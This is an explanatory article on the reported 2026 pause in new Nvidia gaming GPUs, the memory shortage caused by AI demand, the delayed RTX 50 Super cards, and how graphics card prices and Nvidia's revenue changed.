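# How Nvidia's 2026 pause in new gaming GPUs affected graphics card prices and PC gamers

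## What Nvidia was reported to have decided, and how a graphics card gets its price

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that draw a game's images. The same kind of chip also runs AI models, and AI is now a far larger business for Nvidia than gaming. Gamers buy graphics cards, which combine a GPU with its own memory, a circuit board and a cooler. Nvidia's current gaming cards, the RTX 50 series, went on sale during 2025.

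In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia would release no new gaming GPU that year because memory chips were scarce and it was prioritizing AI products. In November 2025, many graphics cards had been selling close to their launch prices. According to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), prices rose 35% in the three months to the start of November 2026. The shortage also made memory more expensive, so some of that rise would probably have happened without the pause.

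### The report of February 2026

Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* (2026) appeared in The Information on 5 February. Its main claim, attributed to two people with direct knowledge of the matter, was that 2026 would be the first year in three decades in which Nvidia released no new gaming GPU. The Information keeps its articles behind a paywall, so most gamers learned of the story from other outlets, which did not always repeat it accurately.

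Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* quotes the central passages. Nvidia had scheduled an incremental update of the RTX 50 line, code-named Kicker, for 2026 and had finished the design. In December 2025, managers told employees and suppliers that they were delaying Kicker, and gave no new date. They cited the memory shortage, the higher prices it had caused, and the need to prioritize memory for AI chips. Gaming outlets generally take Kicker to be the RTX 50 Super, a refresh with more memory. By this account, the public learned of the decision about two months after Nvidia made it.

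Two further claims have weaker support. The first is that the next generation of cards, likely to be called the RTX 60 series, would be delayed. One of the two people said that mass production had been due to start at the end of 2027, and Ma and Liu reported that this too would slip. Lilly, in *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super*, noted that their story gave no length for the delay and inferred that 2028 was the earliest likely date. That year soon appeared in headlines, and heise's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* attributed it to The Information. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026) gave the original date, the end of 2027, as the new one. The second claim is that Nvidia was cutting production of its existing RTX 50 cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) traces this to one of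 The Information's sources, but the figure often attached to it, a cut of up to 40%, comes from separate reports in late 2025.

Nvidia itself confirmed much less. In the statement printed in 80 Level's *We Will Not See New RTX GPUs from NVIDIA in 2026* (2026), the company said demand was strong and memory supply was constrained, and that it continued "to ship all GeForce SKUs" (individual models in its gaming brand). Nvidia had given the same sentences to the German site HardwareLuxx in January, as The FPS Review reported, and to Hardware Unboxed and Wccftech, according to Notebookcheck. It was then responding to a rumour that it had discontinued certain cards, so the statement is weak evidence about the February story, and it neither confirms nor denies a year without launches. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* noted that Nvidia had not officially confirmed a "no launches"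 policy. Nvidia later called memory supply for its gaming business "very tight", according to FRVR, but again gave no launch dates.

Nvidia's finances make the reported choice easy to understand. Gaming GPUs brought in about 8% of its revenue in the nine months to October 2025, down from roughly 35% in the same period of 2022, according to figures from The Information cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026). The division that sells AI chips had an operating margin of about 65%, compared with about 40% for the graphics division. When memory is scarce, those margins give Nvidia good reason to use it in AI products. Tom's Hardware has relayed an unconfirmed claim that Nvidia allocates memory by how much money it can make per gigabyte of VRAM.

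### Why AI demand makes memory scarce

The memory on a graphics card, called VRAM, consists of GDDR6 or the newer GDDR7 chips. Both are forms of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

The largest AI chips use a different form, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* explains that HBM is much faster and earns its makers better margins. It shares manufacturing lines with other kinds of memory, so a factory that makes more HBM can make less of the others. Edward Wilford, of the research firm Omdia, told Consumer Reports that about 70% of what he called relevant capacity was going to HBM, and the three makers were still meeting only about half the demand for it. TrendForce,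 a market researcher, found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by as much as 98% in the first quarter of 2026.

More recently, the market researcher IDC estimated that firm orders for AI and multi-year supply contracts together take up roughly half of the capacity for making DRAM and NAND, the memory used for storage, as Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*. This estimate and Wilford's 70% can both be right, because IDC's covers nearly all memory, while Wilford's covers a narrower pool that he did not define. The shortage affects many products besides graphics cards. IDC forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and a further 12.6% in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The memory makers plan new factories, but these will take years, and IDC expects no relief until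 late 2028.

Gaming cards also compete directly for GDDR7 with Nvidia's own professional products. heise points out that products such as the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which starts at €9,799, use the same GPUs and memory. Even Nvidia's AI business is short of memory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that growth would be "a lot higher" without supply constraints, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*. Data centres brought in $89 billion of the company's $96.2 billion revenue that quarter.

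### From the memory maker to the shop

Nvidia buys GDDR chips from a memory maker and has its GPUs made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It sells the GPU and memory as a bundle, at one price, to board partners. These are companies such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, which add the circuit board and cooler and sell the finished card under their own names. Board partners supply distributors, which supply shops. PC Gamer mentions reports from late 2025 that Nvidia planned to stop including memory with its GPUs, which would have left board partners to find their own.

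Any of these businesses can pass on a higher cost or absorb part of it. In January 2026, for example, Notebookcheck relayed a Wccftech report that Nvidia might be giving up some profit to hold RTX 50 prices down.

In the summer of 2026, higher memory costs passed along the supply chain into graphics card prices. On 26 July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* that rising GDDR6 and GDDR7 costs had pushed up card prices there and that shops had begun stockpiling. MSI raised its distributor price for two versions of the RTX 5080 from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan, or about $1,477 to $1,773, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). Nasir (2026), in *MSI and Colorful raise Nvidia RTX 50-series prices in China*, took the new price lists as a sign that shop prices would follow. On 4 August, Liu (2026) reported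 in *More GPU price hikes loom for Asia* that CFD Sales, a Japanese distributor, had warned that orders for Gigabyte cards would cost 20% to 40% more from that month.

American buyers had not yet seen much change in prices. The cheapest RTX 5060 Ti 16GB in the US cost $569 on 3 August, about the same as in July, according to the price list in Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). One week later, the site reported steep increases at US shops.

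Most of this delay comes from existing stock. A card on a shelf contains memory bought at an older price, and a shop that bought the card before its price rose can keep selling it at the old price until stock runs out. TechSpot wrote in November 2025 that the cards then on sale dated from before the jump in DRAM prices, and that card prices were likely to rise within a few months or sooner.

Popular cards lose this protection first, because shops have to reorder them sooner. In August, TechSpot (2026) gave this as the probable reason that the price of AMD's popular RX 9060 XT 16GB had risen gradually throughout the shortage, while the price of the 8GB version rose more sharply at the end. A shop that expects its next delivery to cost more can also raise the price of the cards it already has. Stockpiling can further shorten the delay before prices rise by taking cheaper cards off the market.

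TechSpot had earlier estimated that if GDDR7 prices tripled, Nvidia's 16GB cards would become at least $250 more expensive and its 12GB cards roughly $200 more expensive. That is about $16 per gigabyte, regardless of the card's price. An extra $250 is 33% of the RTX 5070 Ti's launch price but 58% of the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB's, so a memory shortage causes the largest percentage increases for cheap cards with a lot of VRAM.

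### The cards and their launch prices

The usual reference point for a card's price is its MSRP, the price the maker suggests at launch. Shops may charge more or less. The table lists the US MSRPs that TechSpot uses and pairs each RTX 50 card with the AMD or Intel card closest to it in launch price.

| Nvidia card | VRAM | MSRP | Nearest AMD or Intel card (MSRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8GB | $249 | Intel Arc B580 ($249) |
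| RTX 5060 | 8GB | $299 | AMD RX 9060 XT 8GB ($299) |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB | $379 | AMD RX 9060 XT 16GB ($349) |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB | $429 | AMD RX 9060 XT 16GB ($349) |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $549 | AMD RX 9070 ($549) |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $749 | AMD RX 9070 XT ($599) |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $999 | None |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | $1,999 | None |

Intel also sells the Arc B570, at $219, and AMD added the RX 9050 and RX 9070 GRE to its range in 2026. Nvidia has no close competitor at the high end, so Lilly suggests that it may feel little pressure to release anything faster. AMD's cards use GDDR6 memory. The RTX 5050 also uses GDDR6, according to a leaker quoted in Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX 50-series GPU production reportedly 'paused'*, while the other RTX 50 cards use GDDR7.

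### Two ways of measuring a price

Several board partners sell each model in plain and premium versions through many shops, so "the price of an RTX 5070" can refer to quite different amounts. Two hardware sites publish the most useful price series.

TechSpot records the lowest in-stock price of a new card of each model in ten countries: the US, Canada, Brazil, the UK, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, India, the Philippines and Australia. Its staff chose the countries where most of their readers live. They search price-comparison websites for the cheapest card and check that a buyer can really get it at that price. The card they find is often a basic version, sometimes available at only one shop. To compare countries, TechSpot measures each price against the US launch price converted to the local currency with local tax added, which this reference calls local MSRP.

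The other measure is the median listing price, the middle price among a shop's listings for a model. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* uses it for Newegg, a large American online retailer. Jeffrey Kampman, who wrote the article, prefers the median because it is closer to what a buyer is likely to find in stock. The cheapest card may be a stripped-down version that its maker produces in small numbers to reach an artificially low MSRP. Tom's Hardware also keeps an index of the lowest US prices, which is the source of the $569 figure above.

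Kampman's median price is usually higher than TechSpot's lowest price. In August 2026, the RTX 5070 cost $800 in the US by TechSpot's measure and $900 by Kampman's, and the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB cost $730 and $805. But for the RTX 5090, TechSpot's lowest price was $4,900 and Kampman's median was $4,700. A median can't be below the lowest price in the same set of listings, so the two sites must have used different listings. Most likely they collected prices on different dates, in a month when prices were rising quickly, though the difference may also be partly because TechSpot only counted cards in stock.

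Mixing the two price series can give increases that neither one shows. TechSpot's price for the RTX 5070 rose from $600 in July to $800 in August, or 33%. Kampman's rose from $660 in June to $900 in August, or 36%. Comparing TechSpot's July price with Kampman's August price would give an increase of 50%.

### Why the comparison starts in November 2025

TechSpot (2026) identifies November 2025 as the month when prices were lowest, and other reports from that autumn support this. PC Gamer's *Graphics card price watch* records falling prices and much better availability in the last months of the year. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 Series GPU prices finally hit MSRP and below* reports a Gigabyte RTX 5080 at Newegg for $999.99, almost exactly its launch price. AMD's RX 9070 XT was an exception, still about $100 above its $599 MSRP. November is also a practical starting point for comparison because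 TechSpot's September survey used only one retailer in each country, while its November survey used many, so earlier figures are not properly comparable.

Price increases look larger when measured from the market's low point. The lowest US price Tom's Hardware has recorded for the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB is $379, about $50 under MSRP. A price of $600 would be 58% above that low and 40% above MSRP, so it helps to quote both comparisons where the figures exist.

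The November 2025 figures also predate December, when Nvidia's managers reportedly postponed the refresh, and most cards in shops that November contained memory bought before its price jumped. The figures therefore show the market before either the pause or higher memory prices had much effect. We can't use them to separate the two effects, because both came later, within a few months of each other.

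## The shelved RTX 50 Super cards and the cut in RTX 50 output

Nvidia never announced the RTX 50 Super cards, a refresh that its managers reportedly postponed in December 2025. Nearly everything publicly known about them comes from leakers and unnamed people at board partners. These sources largely agree about the hardware but have repeatedly disagreed about the launch date.

### What the Super cards would have offered

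TechSpot reported in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs leak with more VRAM* that a leaker known as kopite7kimi had posted specifications for three cards, each an existing model with 50% more VRAM. According to Club386's *Upcoming Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs receive VRAM upgrade*, Nvidia would sell them at the launch prices of the current cards.

| Planned card | VRAM (current card) | GPU cores (current card) | Power (current card) | Expected price |
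|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Super | 18GB (12GB) | 6,400 (6,144) | 275W (250W) | $549 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24GB (16GB) | 8,960 (8,960) | 350W (300W) | $749 |
| RTX 5080 Super | 24GB (16GB) | 10,752 (10,752) | 415W (360W) | $999 |

Only the RTX 5070 Super would have had more cores (the GPU's arithmetic units), and only 4% more. The RTX 5080 Super's memory would have run about 7% faster. TweakTown's *NVIDIA told AIB partners it has NOT canceled RTX 50 SUPER plans* put the expected performance gains at 7% to 16%. The upper end looks optimistic for GPUs that barely change, although Club386 suggested that the higher power limits might let them run at higher frequencies.

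Extra VRAM makes little difference to a game that already fits in the card's memory. When a game needs more, the card must fetch data from the PC's much slower main memory, so the game may stutter or the player may have to lower the texture quality. TechSpot judged that 12GB and 16GB were enough for the games of the time but might not be in the coming years. A Super card's main benefit would therefore have been a longer useful life, especially for buyers of the RTX 5070, which has the least VRAM of the three. Club386 thought 18GB should be enough for that card even in modern games.

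The expected prices mattered as much as the capacity. An RTX 5070 at $549 costs about $46 per gigabyte of VRAM, while an 18GB version at the same price would have cost about $31 per gigabyte. Gamers who postponed buying a card in late 2025 were in effect waiting for a price cut.

### The cost of 3GB memory chips

A GPU reaches its memory through a set of connections called a bus. Each memory chip on these cards uses 32 bits of the bus, so the RTX 5080, with a 256-bit bus, has eight chips. Each holds 2GB, for a total of 16GB. A wider bus would require a new GPU design, so the simplest way to reach 24GB is to replace the 2GB chips with 3GB ones. The RTX 5070 has a 192-bit bus and six chips, so the same swap would have raised its memory from 12GB to 18GB.

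Nvidia already had more profitable uses for 3GB chips. In November 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Rumored To Be Delayed* suggested that the company might favour the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a professional card with up to 96GB of memory, and the laptop version of the RTX 5090. A 96GB card needs 32 of these chips, enough for four RTX 5080 Supers. At $999 each, those four cards would sell for about $4,000, less than half the price of one professional card.

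In July 2026 the hardware site VideoCardz reported, citing its sources, that a 3GB GDDR7 chip cost $60 to $70 and a 2GB chip about $20. Other outlets repeated the figures, but they all come from that one report. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026) makes clear that the $20 is for a whole 2GB chip, not per gigabyte. The 3GB chips therefore cost roughly twice as much per gigabyte, and without that gap there would be much less reason to hold the cards back.

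*Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) described the 3GB chips as costing two to three times as much as 2GB chips. At the reported prices, they cost 3 to 3.5 times as much per chip, or 2 to 2.3 times as much per gigabyte. The memory costs for a card with eight chips are as follows.

| Card | Chips | Price per chip | Total memory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
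| 16GB | 8 × 2GB | $20 | $160 |
| 24GB | 8 × 3GB | $60–70 | $480–560 |

The larger card's memory costs $320 to $400 more. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly on hold* gave a larger gap because it put the current RTX 5080's memory at $120, but that is the price of six 2GB chips rather than the card's eight.

Most of the difference comes from the high price of 3GB chips. At the 2GB chips' rate of $10 per gigabyte, 24GB would cost $240, which is $80 more than 16GB. The other $240 to $320 of the difference is the premium for the denser chips.

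The extra memory cost equals 32% to 40% of the RTX 5080 Super's expected $999 price and 43% to 53% of the RTX 5070 Ti Super's expected $749. The RTX 5070 Super needs only six chips, but they would still add $240 to $300, or 44% to 55% of its expected $549 price. These figures cover only the chips, before board partners, distributors and shops add their margins. Nvidia could hardly have kept the expected prices in July 2026, even if it had wanted to launch the cards.

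Sources disagree on whether Nvidia or its board partners buy the memory, so it is less clear who would have paid for it. TechSpot wrote that board partners had been buying their own since 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super Refresh Faces Launch Uncertainty* (2026) repeated a similar account from Tom's Hardware, which dated the change to late 2025. But TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPUs rumored to be ready* still described Nvidia as supplying both the GPU and the VRAM. If partners buy the memory, they would lose money on every card priced close to MSRP, and TechSpot expected that they would then make none. If Nvidia still sells the GPU and memory together, it would have to accept a lower margin or charge partners more.

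### A launch date that kept moving

According to Club386, gamers had expected Nvidia to show the Super cards at the CES trade show in January 2026 and start selling them in the second quarter. On 7 November 2025, the leaker Uniko's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had cancelled the cards because 3GB chips could not reach the consumer market, Tom's Guide (2025) reported. Another leaker, MEGAsizeGPU, replied that Nvidia had only delayed the launch from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super cards probably not cancelled, but are delayed*.

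The cards did not appear at CES. Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the hardware supply chain, then reported that Nvidia had told partners the delay was indefinite, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners*. This report is more consistent with The Information's account, in which Nvidia's managers gave no new date, than with MEGAsizeGPU's claim of a third-quarter launch.

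Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 "SUPER" GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors* (2026) listed AI demand, the cost of memory and the lack of a new AMD generation before 2027 as reasons for the delay. Wccftech doubted the last one. The first two are hard to separate because AI demand is a large part of why memory became so expensive.

By June 2026 rumours about the launch date conflicted again. Hayton (2026), in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027*, reported a rumoured early 2027 launch, while MEGAsizeGPU still thought 2026 was possible. In July, VideoCardz reported that at least one board partner had received RTX 50 Super products and that Nvidia had told the partner to wait because of the price of 3GB chips. TechRadar took these products to be GPUs rather than finished cards. Delivery of either would support The Information's claim that the design was complete. Club386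 thought cancellation was unlikely once the hardware had reached that stage.

Some of the other evidence is weak. Seasonic, which makes power supplies, added the three Super models to its online wattage calculator. It listed the RTX 5080 Super at 415W, the figure in the leaked specifications, so Seasonic may have copied the leak.

Reports about the card changed three times in two weeks that autumn. On 30 October, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas* (Lilly, 2026) relayed a claim that a 24GB RTX 5080 would replace the current card around CES in January 2027. *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model* (Silva) linked the plan to a disputed rumour that Nvidia was ending production of the RTX 5090. Without the RTX 5090, the new card would have been the top choice for gamers.

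Three days later, *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* (Lilly, 2026) reported that board partners had not received the materials they needed to design their own versions, which made a January launch unlikely. The latest report, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026), came on 11 November. Nvidia had reportedly dropped the 24GB card because GDDR7 was too expensive and would continue with the 16GB one.

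None of this is official, and even reputable leakers have got the date wrong. TechSpot says MEGAsizeGPU has a good record on Nvidia, but the third-quarter launch never happened. The November report covered only the RTX 5080, so it doesn't show whether the RTX 5070 Super and RTX 5070 Ti Super are still planned.

### What Nvidia released in 2026

Nvidia had still not announced a refresh by 2 November, and Lilly wrote on 11 November that none had appeared. The earliest date then reported for one was January 2027.

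Club386 notes that Nvidia has released GeForce generations about two years apart since 2016, so years without a new one are normal. An April CNBC report cited by TrendForce, however, said 2026 could be the first such year in nearly three decades. The Information's claim was stronger because it also ruled out a mid-generation refresh.

By July, Nvidia had relaunched the RTX 3060 12GB, which first went on sale in 2021, according to Khan (2026) in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs*. The card uses GDDR6, so it doesn't take any of the GDDR7 needed for the RTX 5060 and faster cards. It also has more VRAM than the 8GB RTX 5050 and RTX 5060, though its GPU is two generations older. Khan saw the relaunch as an attempt to keep the market stable. It gave budget buyers another option, but it doesn't contradict The Information's report, because the GPU isn't new.

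A rumoured budget card, an RTX 5050 with 9GB of VRAM made up of three 3GB chips, seems to have met the same problem as the Super series. At the July prices the chips would cost $180 to $210, or at least 72% of the existing RTX 5050's $249 launch price. VideoCardz reported that Nvidia had put this card on hold too, and Khan thought Nvidia had probably cancelled it. Gamers may not have lost much, since PC Gamer expected the extra gigabyte to give a slight boost at best, and only if the price stayed the same. It also expected most of these cards to go to companies that sell complete PCs.

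Nvidia also kept working on DLSS, its software that uses AI to produce part of a game's image. By July, TechSpot had seen a new version, DLSS 5, running in several games. By early November, reviewers at HotHardware, the site Lilly writes for, had received laptops using Nvidia's RTX Spark platform, but neither these laptops nor DLSS 5 gives desktop owners more VRAM.

### When the RTX 60 series might arrive

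The main evidence about the next generation is still The Information's February report that mass production would slip from the end of 2027. Club386 inferred that Nvidia had originally planned to launch the cards at CES in January 2028. If so, the cards were already due around the start of 2028, despite headlines about a delay "until 2028", and a real delay would push them later into that year or beyond.

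The RTX 50 series launched in January 2025. Even a launch in January 2028 would leave three years between generations, compared with the usual two. The outlook for memory gives little reason to expect an earlier one. SK Hynix predicts that 2027 will be the industry's worst year for supply and that demand will exceed supply even beyond 2030, according to TechSpot. IDC is less pessimistic and forecasts some relief in late 2028.

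### How large was the cut in output?

The reported cut in production of existing RTX 50 cards matters more for 2026 prices than the missing Super cards, because it would directly reduce the number of cards in shops. But TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) notes that The Information gave no percentage for the cut.

A leaker on X put the cut in RTX 50 output at 15% to 20%, and TechRadar guessed that The Information's sources meant a similar figure. Separate reports in late 2025 put it at up to 40%. None of these numbers comes from Nvidia, and they are hard to interpret without a baseline. A company that makes 20% fewer cards than it had planned may still make as many as it did the year before.

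Nvidia's statement that it was still shipping every GeForce model doesn't rule out a cut, because it could have been making fewer of each.

A large fall in output should eventually reduce Nvidia's sales, so its accounts can be used as an indirect test. Gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the three months to October 2025, up 30% on the year before, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. Nvidia's 2026 results divide all its revenue between data centres and "Edge Computing", so gaming must be part of Edge Computing.

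Nvidia reported Edge Computing revenue of $7.2 billion for the three months to July 2026. This rose to $8.2 billion for the three months to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The earlier quarters in the table can be calculated from the growth rates published with those results.

| Quarter | Edge Computing revenue | Change on a year earlier |
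|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | about $5.8 billion | – |
| February–April 2026 | about $6.4 billion | – |
| May–July 2026 | $7.2 billion | +27% |
| August–October 2026 | $8.2 billion | +42% |

Edge Computing revenue rose in both quarters after The Information's report. We would not expect that if Nvidia had sharply reduced its sales of gaming cards, but there are other possible explanations. About a quarter of Edge Computing revenue in late 2025, roughly $1.5 billion, came from something other than gaming. If gaming had stayed at $4.3 billion, the rest would have had to grow to $3.9 billion in a year to produce the latest total. Such rapid growth seems unlikely, but the published totals don't rule it out.

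Higher prices are the more likely reason that a fall in unit sales would not show up in the accounts. If a company sells 100 cards at $600 each and, a year later, 80 cards at $810 each, it has sold 20% fewer cards at a 35% higher price, and its revenue has risen by 8%.

If Nvidia's gaming revenue grew as fast as Edge Computing as a whole, it rose 27% in May to July 2026. With 15% to 20% fewer cards sold, average income per card would have had to rise by 49% to 59%. With 40% fewer, it would have had to more than double. Shop prices had not risen nearly that far. In July the cheapest RTX 5070 in the US cost $600, only 9% above its MSRP. A large fall in units during those months is therefore hard to reconcile with the accounts, unless sales had shifted heavily towards expensive models.

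The figures for the three months to October are less clear. If units fell by 15% to 20%, income per card would have had to rise by 67% to 78%, and some shop prices had risen by about that much. In August the cheapest RTX 5060 Ti 16GB in the US cost $730, or 70% above MSRP, although the RTX 5070 was only 46% above its own. A moderate cut could therefore go unnoticed in the latest figures if Nvidia's income per card rose as quickly as shop prices. A 40% cut would still require income per card to rise by about 137%.

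Nvidia's revenue per card also depends on whether it still sells memory to board partners in a bundle with the GPU. If it does, higher memory prices increase its revenue even when it makes no extra profit and ships no extra cards. If partners now buy their own memory, Nvidia receives less per card than it otherwise would, and rising revenue is stronger evidence that it sold more GPUs. Because it is unclear who buys the memory, every figure in the table could be read either way.

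S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin on Nvidia's gaming business at 58.46% in the quarter to July, about 1.5 percentage points higher than analysts had expected. So if Nvidia was absorbing any of the rise in memory costs, it was not enough to push that margin below expectations by then. But its managers warned that memory would put pressure on margins. In November the company forecast an overall gross margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, down from about 75%.

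Nvidia's November results included little about gaming launches. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said in the announcement that "our roadmap is on track", but the product she named was Vera Rubin, an AI computing platform. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Gaming and everything else made up about 7%, so Nvidia could sell far fewer gaming cards without much effect on its total revenue.

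Checking whether Nvidia cut output requires a count of cards. Jon Peddie Research, the market research firm that published Blackwood's article, estimates how many graphics cards the industry ships each quarter and what share each maker has. Multiplying the total by Nvidia's share gives its shipments, which can be compared with the same quarter a year earlier. The share alone could mislead, because it can stay the same while the market shrinks. Even a fall in shipments would not prove that Nvidia chose to make fewer cards, since gamers also buy fewer when prices rise.

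## The 16GB mid-range cards from November 2025 to July 2026

Nvidia's accounts don't list how many cards of each model it sold, but shop prices offer some clues, because a shortage of one model should raise its price more than the prices of others. The RTX 5070 Ti and the two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti are useful to compare because all three use GDDR7 memory. The two RTX 5060 Ti cards also have the same GPU and differ mainly in their amount of VRAM.

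In February 2026, TechSpot (2026) compared the lowest in-stock US prices for graphics cards with those of November 2025. It repeated the survey in April and July.

| Card | MSRP | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti (16GB) | $749 | $730 | $1,000 | $990 | $960 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $429 | $400 | $500 | $500 | $570 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | $379 | $340 | $350 | $390 | $360 |

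The US had some of the largest increases. Across TechSpot's ten countries, local prices changed by the following averages.

| Card | Nov–Feb | Feb–Apr | Apr–Jul | Nov–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti | +25% | −3% | about 0% | +22% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | +21% | +2% | +2% | +26% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | +11% | −3% | −5% | +2% |

Both 16GB cards therefore had most of their eight-month increase in the first three months.

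### Prices rose before the February report

Much of that first increase came before The Information published its story on 5 February. By mid-January, the cheapest RTX 5070 Ti in the US had risen from $730 to $830, and the cheapest RTX 5060 Ti 16GB from $400 to about $460, according to TechSpot. Roughly two weeks later, the cheapest RTX 5070 Ti cost $899 and most versions cost more than $1,000, according to Club386's *In-stock Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 Ti hits $1,000*. TechSpot doesn't give exact dates for its February prices, but Murtaza (2026) had already reported the $1,000 figure in *Gamers be damned* by 16 February.

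Prices were already well on their way up when news of the pause came out, so the news can't have started the rise. The decisions behind the news could still have contributed, because Nvidia's managers had reportedly postponed the RTX 50 Super in December and shops were having trouble getting some cards by mid-January.

Tracking only the lowest price can also make the rise look smoother than it was. On 16 January, the cheapest RTX 5070 Ti cost $829 at Amazon and $1,039 at Newegg, according to price lists compiled in Mujtaba's *RTX 50 Series Supply Crisis Explained*. Once the few cards at around $830 sold out, the lowest price could jump by $200 without any shop changing its prices.

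### Had Nvidia discontinued the RTX 5070 Ti?

TechSpot and the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed made the supply problem public in mid-January, when both published the same findings. TechSpot had asked board partners for RTX 5070 Ti cards to compare in a review, and none could supply any. An Asus press representative said the model was "end of life", meaning Asus would make no more of it, and confirmed this when asked again. Asus said the same about the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB.

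Australian retailers told TechSpot that they could no longer buy the RTX 5070 Ti from board partners or distributors. They expected this to continue until at least the end of March, although nobody had told them the card was end of life. They could still order reasonable quantities of the 8GB RTX 5060 and RTX 5060 Ti. Supplies of the 12GB RTX 5070 had fallen but not stopped.

Nvidia responded that it was still shipping every GeForce model. Asus then changed its account twice. It first said the original message had been about "streamlining some models" because GPUs were in short supply, and that Nvidia had no plan to end either card. A few hours later, Asus said it had not discontinued the cards and had no plans to stop selling them.

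PC Gamer's *Asus and MSI have now both clarified the RTX 5070 Ti hasn't* printed that last statement in full. The statement blamed "incomplete information" from a press representative and acknowledged that the memory shortage had temporarily affected production and restocking. Contacts at Asus told PC Gamer that nobody in its Europe, Middle East and Africa team had heard of the card being discontinued. MSI said it had no plan to discontinue any model.

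Mujtaba sided more fully with Nvidia, citing unnamed industry sources who said that all RTX 50 cards were still in production and that Nvidia favoured no model or amount of VRAM. Other reports contradict the second claim. The FPS Review reported that the tech site Benchlife had heard from several board partners and component suppliers that Nvidia would adjust supplies of the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5060 Ti 16GB first. KitGuru's *Nvidia reportedly prioritising 8GB graphics cards amid rising memory costs* relayed a Board Channels post saying that the two 8GB cards and the RTX 5070 might make up to 75% of a quarter's shipments.

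The RTX 5070 Ti was still on sale in all ten countries in July, so Asus's first answer was wrong, or at least badly worded. But there was a shortage. In February, retailers told TechSpot they were selling the last of the stock shipped months earlier and had received very few new cards since.

Gigabyte's chief executive, Eddie Lin, gave one reason Nvidia might make fewer of some models. In an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte CEO explains Nvidia's potential GPU supply strategy amid crushing memory shortages* (2026), he said Nvidia would calculate how much revenue each type of card brought in per gigabyte of memory and reduce the share of those that brought in least. Dividing launch prices by VRAM gives these figures.

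| Card | VRAM | MSRP | MSRP per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB | $429 | $26.81 |
| RTX 5060 | 8GB | $299 | $37.38 |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $549 | $45.75 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $749 | $46.81 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB | $379 | $47.38 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $999 | $62.44 |

The RTX 5060 Ti 16GB comes last by a wide margin. The memory in one card is enough for two 8GB versions, whose launch prices total $758, compared with $429 for the 16GB card, though Nvidia would also have to supply a second GPU.

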